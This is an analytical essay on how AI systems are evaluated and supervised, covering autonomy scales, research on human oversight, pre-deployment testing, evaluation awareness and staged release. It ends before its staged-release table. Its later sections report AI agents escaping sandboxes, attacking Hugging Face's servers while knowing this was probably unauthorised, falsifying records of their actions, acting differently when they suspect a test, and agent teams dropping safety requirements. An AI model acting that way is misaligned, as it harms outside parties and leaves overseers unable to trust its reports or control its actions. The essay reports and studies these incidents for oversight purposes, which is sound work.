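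Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "formal verification" to mean many different things. A regulator should therefore ask exactly what a company has proved, and under which assumptions, before giving it credit for a "verified" product.

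The 123 libraries are also conventional software, not neural networks, so the proofs don't show that anyone could prove a mammogram reader finds tumours or a taxi recognises school buses. But every AI product contains conventional software too. The maker of the mammogram reader could prove that no image file, however damaged, would crash the program that opens it. The developer of the software agent could prove that its payment software never releases more than $500 without a valid approval, but could not prove in the same way that the agent had chosen the right supplier.

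Such a proof could also reduce the problem of updates. If the payment software sits outside the model and checks every payment, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The developer could then replace the model without proving the limit again, but would still need new tests of how well the agent chooses suppliers.

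## Limiting autonomy to what people can supervise

If nobody can show that a system is safe when it acts alone, its developer can give it less autonomy and rely on human judgement where the evidence is weak. For example, nobody can prove that a software agent will choose the right supplier, so its developer could have it recommend one and let a person decide. This helps only if the person catches the system's mistakes.

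### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. At the lowest of five levels, the program just displays the model's answer. At the second, the model picks between paths a programmer wrote, such as sending a customer's message to billing or to repairs. At the third, it chooses which tool to run, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to take another step. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people set in advance.

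At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can block messages to outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might send them in a way no developer had thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, agent products, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They expect more autonomous agents to be more helpful because they need less guidance. But they expect the risks to safety, security and privacy to grow too, partly because a small error early in a long task can lead to larger ones. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They think people should keep some control over even the most capable systems, although some supporters of full autonomy hope it would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger.

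Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

The review lists possible harms without measuring how often they occur, so it cannot show how quickly risk grows with autonomy. Its definition of full autonomy also misses some dangerous systems, such as a driverless taxi, which doesn't write code but makes turns that nobody approves. Yet the definition covers a programming agent that writes and runs code all day on an isolated computer, where it can do little damage. The missile alarm is good evidence for human checks, but the people who responded to it had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, and many supervisors of AI systems have neither.

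### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what the user still has to do. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before each action.

| Level | User's role | How the agent might arrange a team's travel | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
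| 1 | Operator | Looks up fares when the user asks | Plan the work and start or approve each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Books flights while the user books hotels | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and books the trip but asks about preferences | Give advice and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Arranges everything but asks before paying | Approve or reject important actions |
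| 5 | Observer | Arranges and pays for everything | Read the log and use an emergency off switch |

Many other scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. It adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead ranks agents by their authority. At its highest level, an agent can give some of its authority to other agents. This makes supervision harder, because a user who stops the first agent may not know which others are still working.

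The best-known scale, from the engineering association SAE International, rates cars' autonomy from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human backup within its approved conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

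The SAE levels define both when a car may drive itself and what the driver must do. The five user roles don't include such conditions, so a developer would need to add them. For example, the travel agent might act at level 4 for domestic flights and at level 2 for trips that need a visa.

Neither scale ranks systems by safety. A Level 2 car can be more dangerous than a Level 4 car because it depends on a driver who has little to do and may stop paying attention.

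### Evidence for moving up a level

At each higher level, the system takes over more of the work from people, so the developer should show that it can do that work safely. A carmaker that wants to move from Level 2 to Level 3 should show that the car detects when it needs help and that drivers can respond in the time it gives them. To reach Level 4, the carmaker should show that the car can stop somewhere safe without help.

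The developer of a software agent can gather much of this evidence while the agent is at the lower level of autonomy. Before the travel agent stops asking about preferences, the developer could record what it would have booked without asking and count how often users wanted something else. Before the agent starts paying without approval, the developer could examine the payments it proposed. As with the test tasks described earlier, the developer would need about 3,000 representative proposals, none of them harmful, to show that the rate of harmful proposals is below one in 1,000.

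However, someone has to check those proposals carefully. If users approved them without reading them, 3,000 approvals would show very little about the agent.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with particular tools and in a particular setting. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent doesn't exceed that level. The certifier would then run private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

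Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure autonomy. Testers first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, they repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. If that rate is 90%, and the travel agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 93% with advice, it would be at level 3.

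This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how much supervision it needs to be safe. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone would reach level 5, even if it sent passport details to strangers in some of the others. A certifier should therefore also limit harmful failures and test whether users prevent them. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do the same thing.

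### Rules that rely on people

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely using a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The necessary measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

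Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how quickly. A provider of mammogram software could give radiologists clear explanations, training and an override button without knowing whether they would notice a wrong result. To find out, a regulator will have to ask for evidence from actual use.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for the model's own behaviour. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), it would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand. Any violation would count as a failure, even if the agent completed its task. Microsoft published the draft in September, asked for comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the code. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct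 for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027.

Such training could make human control easier, because a stop button is less useful if an agent tries to get round it. But the code only describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so the company would still need to test whether they behave that way. The code is also voluntary, so Microsoft could relax it if competitors offered more autonomous agents.

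The strictest proposal comes from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law, and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described its level of support as unclear when its sponsors announced it.

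The bill limits capability more than autonomy. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. Depending on how regulators read "broad range", this might cover models already on sale. The bill would ban a model that met the definition even if a person approved every action, while allowing a less capable agent to work unsupervised on a hospital's computers. The ban makes most sense if no human could reliably supervise a system more capable than people. For less capable systems, people can test whether supervision works.

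### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements with each switch. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, but waited another second before sounding an alarm and starting to slow the car, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car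 drove itself.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. She looked up about a second before the crash, too late to stop. At 44 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 57 metres to stop, and the car covered that distance in 2.9 seconds. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

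The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It relied on them to supervise the cars, but it rarely reviewed the videos it recorded of them, which could have shown that some were not watching the road.

### Experiments on attention and trust

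Even people who are paying attention often trust a machine too much. In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable.

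Experts can make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to score how suspicious 50 mammograms looked and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
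| High | 82% | 46% |

The study was small, and doctors may behave differently when a real patient depends on them. But the gap is so large that hospitals should not assume radiologists will correct the software's mistakes. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong score more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Rare mistakes are especially hard to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for particular objects. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an AI improves and makes fewer errors, its supervisor could therefore become less likely to notice those that remain.

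Drivers also need time to understand what is happening on the road. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time to resume control was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

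Drivers usually respond faster in an emergency. A review of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to touch the wheel or pedals. But Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of their steering. A carmaker that uses the average response time as its safety margin would therefore leave many drivers with too little time.

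### How people supervise software agents

More data exists on supervision of programming agents than of most other kinds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined use of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million actions by agents customers had built on the company's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

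Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary. That seems plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of good supervision. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed.

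The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people would watch a screen closely for that long. People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

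*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. A perfect supervisor would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so the rate alone does not show that users are careless. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a developer needs to know how many of the approved ones were harmful.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the experiments on rare errors support its argument. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

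In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they expected people to perform checks that research suggests they usually can't perform well. He argues that such policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift blame from the people who chose it to the staff who use it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

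Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so it may apply less well to machines that someone can switch off. But he is right that a company should have to show that its human supervisor prevents harm before it gets credit for having one.

### Designing systems that people can supervise

The best reply to this criticism is that many supervisors fail because their job is impossible, and engineers can make it manageable. They can start by limiting what an agent can do. An agent that arranges travel needs access to the team's calendar and a payment card with a spending limit, but not to the payroll. Restricting its access limits the damage if the supervisor misses an error or someone hides malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads.

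Engineers can also make actions reversible. The agent could save emails as drafts or wait ten minutes before sending them, and it could hold a hotel room before paying for it. The supervisor then has more time to notice a mistake.

Asking for approval only when an action has serious consequences would greatly reduce the supervisor's workload. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, while checking only the irreversible 0.8% would take 8 minutes.

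It is hard to decide which actions are serious. About half of the actions in Anthropic's sample involved software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes, so the share of serious actions may be higher in other fields. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its own actions are consequential. Developers should therefore enforce simple rules outside the model, such as a payment limit, rather than leave the decision entirely to the agent.

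Agents can still help people supervise them by asking questions, though an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Developers can also use automatic checks to block dangerous actions. Willison prefers Claude Code's automatic mode to constant approvals, but notes that it would have failed to stop the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. Automatic checks avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they may miss the same kind of attack every time, so they are most useful alongside limited permissions.

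Finally, the system needs a stop function that works under realistic conditions. It should stop every agent the system has started and leave the task in a safe state. A driverless taxi that switched off on a railway crossing would be more dangerous than one that kept moving. Developers should test the function regularly while the system is busy, since a test on an idle system may not show how the function behaves in the middle of a task.

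### Evidence that a supervisor can intervene

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice a problem, understand it and stop the system in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous steps have succeeded, the supervisor prevents only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the harm. An agent that would cause harm once in 1,000 tasks without supervision would still cause it about once in 3,700. Human supervision at this level is useful, but it can't make a dangerous agent extremely safe.

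The time limit can be written as

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the first sign of trouble until the harm occurs. A developer should measure these times with the people who will do the job, during normal shifts and with the usual number of systems to watch. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If 5% of supervisors need 20 seconds to stop an agent that can do serious damage in 10, the design is unsafe even if most of them need only 5.

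The developer can test whether supervisors notice problems by mixing realistic but harmless errors into their normal work. If a supervisor catches all 59 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that she misses no more than 5% of errors like them. The errors must be rare, or she will be more alert than usual. If one in every 100 approval requests contains a planted error, the test needs 5,900 requests, which would take one person about a year at 16 a day. Testing several people together would be faster, but the combined result might not show that one of them approves everything.

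The company should also name the person responsible on each shift and show that she has the authority to stop the system. A supervisor who knows how to stop a fleet of taxis may still hesitate if her manager will blame her for the lost fares. Records of past interventions, including those that turned out to be unnecessary, can show whether the company supports supervisors who intervene.

The company should repeat these tests when the supervisor's work changes, for instance when she goes from watching 5 agents to 50. If the results are poor, it can slow the agents down, reduce their permissions or add staff. If the company still can't show that she would intervene in time, the regulator should treat the system as unsupervised and require evidence that it is safe enough without her.

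## Whether tests before deployment predict behaviour in use

Most evidence about how a system behaves without supervision comes from tests before its release, and people disagree about how much those tests reveal. Supporters of requiring developers to prove safety before release expect tests to reveal many of a dangerous system's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover more of them through gradual use. The case for requiring good test results before release would be strong if they reliably meant few accidents. Otherwise, developers would spend heavily on testing and the public would gain little protection.

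A good result can mislead for four reasons, and more testing of the same kind removes only one of them.

| Reason | Example | Effect of more tests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A hospital's scanners differ from those that produced the test images | A more precise answer about the wrong scanners |
| Too few trials | An agent that deletes the wrong files once in 5,000 tasks will usually pass a test of 500 | The fault eventually appears |
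| Interaction with other systems | Two agents each leave a safety check to the other | None, if the developer tests each agent alone |
| Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising or suspecting that it is being tested | A model behaves better when it suspects a test | Little, and perhaps false confidence |

Suppose an AI system that reads mammograms finds 80% of cancers in test images but only 70% at a hospital with older scanners. A test with ten times the 683 cancers in the earlier example would measure the 80% more precisely but would be no more likely to reveal the lower rate at the hospital.

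### Prediction software in hospitals

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from medicine, because doctors often find out later which patients were ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

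Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

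Distribution shift explains only part of the difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well in Epic's test by detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The four reasons above don't cover this problem with what the test measured, and adding more patients would not have fixed it.

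Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. In one study, the same sepsis model scored between 0.54 and 0.72 at nine hospitals. Readers can also use the review to compare Epic's own figures with those of outsiders.

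| What the Epic tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures predicted performance well for the first three tools and poorly for the other three. Some of the outside studies covered only particular patients, such as people with cancer or HIV, which may explain part of the gap. But hospitals treat those patients too, and a hospital could not have known from Epic's figures which of the six tools would perform worse than reported.

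Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. So a developer's tests can predict performance in use, at least when the developer has corrected its definitions and adapted the software to the hospital.

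Even then, a hospital could not safely copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more patients. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

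### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls allow a broader comparison because they cover many products. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the substantial-equivalence route, which doesn't require a trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to recall records from November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by this route. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

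Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of those without it. The comparison adjusts for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded.

This is still only an association, and a company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues think this may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly, but these companies may also have more customers to notice faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. The study also compares devices with and without clinical validation, so it can't show whether better validation results predict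 fewer recalls.

The same data weaken the case for relying on correcting faults after release. When the study ended, companies had not resolved 59% of the recalls, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### A trial in real use

The strongest evidence for any of the three systems in this account comes from a trial of an AI mammogram reader in Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening with AI. The software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

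| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the main outcome, since a cancer that appears soon after a clear result may be one the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group would pass if its rate was convincingly less than 20% above the other group's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, but the interval doesn't establish a reduction because it includes increases of up to 18%. An earlier analysis of the trial found that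 AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This trial avoids most of the problems that make test results misleading. The women were ordinary patients, so there was little distribution shift, at least for Sweden. The researchers also measured how the software and the radiologists performed together, including any tendency to trust a wrong suggestion, which a test on archived images would have missed. They then waited two years to see who developed cancer.

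The trial's results apply less well to other settings. It took place in one country with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. In the experiment on wrong suggestions described earlier, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. The trial also took almost five years from the first patient to the full results, and a maker that retrains its software each year would have released several new versions in that time. Lead author Kristina Lång called for continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such software.

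The trial also does not clearly support either side of the debate. The researchers gathered strong evidence before recommending wide use, as supporters of a burden of proof want, but they could get it only by using the software on more than 50,000 women.

### Teams of agents

Developers usually test a software agent by itself, but customers increasingly run several together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also does so in a team. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model.

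One of the agents' jobs was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers asked that it catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Keeping the average to $1,000 meant treating no more than 14 patients and missing at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

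Teams of agents put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On the second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer that had tested Mythos Preview teams only on the news job would have had no warning of the much larger gap on sepsis.

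Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did notice. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, 84% of the average gap disappeared. The explanation worked less well for the news task. It is normally good for an agent to keep to its assigned task, because changing other people's work uninvited can do damage. The fault therefore lay more in how the team divided the work than in any one agent, and testing a single agent could not have revealed it.

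Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. In most cases, this brought behaviour roughly back to that of the single agent.

The experiment is limited because it used only Claude models and relied on another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour. It also set goals that were impossible to meet together, so it may exaggerate how often teams sacrifice safety in ordinary work. Each combination of model and team had only about 30 runs, so a failure that never appeared could still happen in nearly 10% of runs. But the results are a good reason to test agents in the arrangement customers will use, with the same number of agents and the same division of work.

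### Evaluation awareness

A model can sometimes detect that a task is a test, perhaps because the names look invented or the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. If it behaves better as a result, it will behave worse in use than it did in the test.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

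The fall from 39% could mean that the new model is less inclined to break out, better at spotting tests, or both. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had almost the same rate, 3.3%. If Opus 5.5 was less suspicious of being tested, as Anthropic's comparison suggests, suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model may have dismissed the possibility and carried on as usual, so the figure does not show that it was sure it was being tested, or that it would have behaved badly otherwise. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model wonders about testing during ordinary work. If it did so in 96%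 of real tasks too, the tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

The finding does mean that the tests provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model expresses this suspicion in 960 of them. Even if the model did nothing harmful in the other 40, its rate of harmful behaviour when it has no suspicion could be as high as 7%. Some of those 40 tests may not count either, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so.

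Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real customers' requests with harmless copies of the tools. They can also check whether a model behaves differently in runs where its output mentions that it might be in a test, although those runs may differ in other ways. The most direct check is to compare test results with monitored behaviour in use, which is possible only after some kind of release.

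### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI safety test turned into an attack on another company. The test measured the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a secret code. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution.

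OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but on 8 July agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running their own commands on its servers and obtaining some private data.

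The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. They had worked out the secret codes within hours, but they wrongly concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but took part anyway.

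OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

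Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the account of the warning signs in May comes from the company.

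The incident complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness. These agents knew that software would score them, and this knowledge made them behave worse. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false output, though only in small trials. A developer therefore needs to keep its test records where the agents can't change them.

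It also shows how a small test can miss a rare event. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of revealing this, while a run with 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Once the board existed, other agents would find it and join, so the behaviour would no longer be rare. The usual arithmetic of failure rates assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which would be badly wrong here.

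#### When the test is the hazard

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause the harm they are meant to measure, especially if the developer removes safeguards to find out what a model can do. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe also happened during a test. Before starting a hazardous test, a developer should therefore have to show that it is safe enough, with evidence that the isolation works and that someone is watching and can stop every agent quickly. Agents should also have an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message boards were among the 198 that no model had solved.

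OpenAI isolated the model most responsible and delayed some of its training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

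Stronger isolation makes tests safer but less realistic. Once deployed, an agent that arranges travel will use the live internet, with advertisements, broken pages and perhaps hidden malicious instructions. If its developer tests it only on saved copies of websites, the results may not predict how it behaves on live ones. Some of the evidence will have to come from limited real-world use with safeguards in place.

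According to METR, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what in training caused the worst ones. Without a common log, nobody can tell whether OpenAI had more incidents than its competitors or only disclosed more.

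### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and expands access only if the results are good. The table shows how this might work for a software agent that does 20 tasks a day for each user, with two weeks at each stage.

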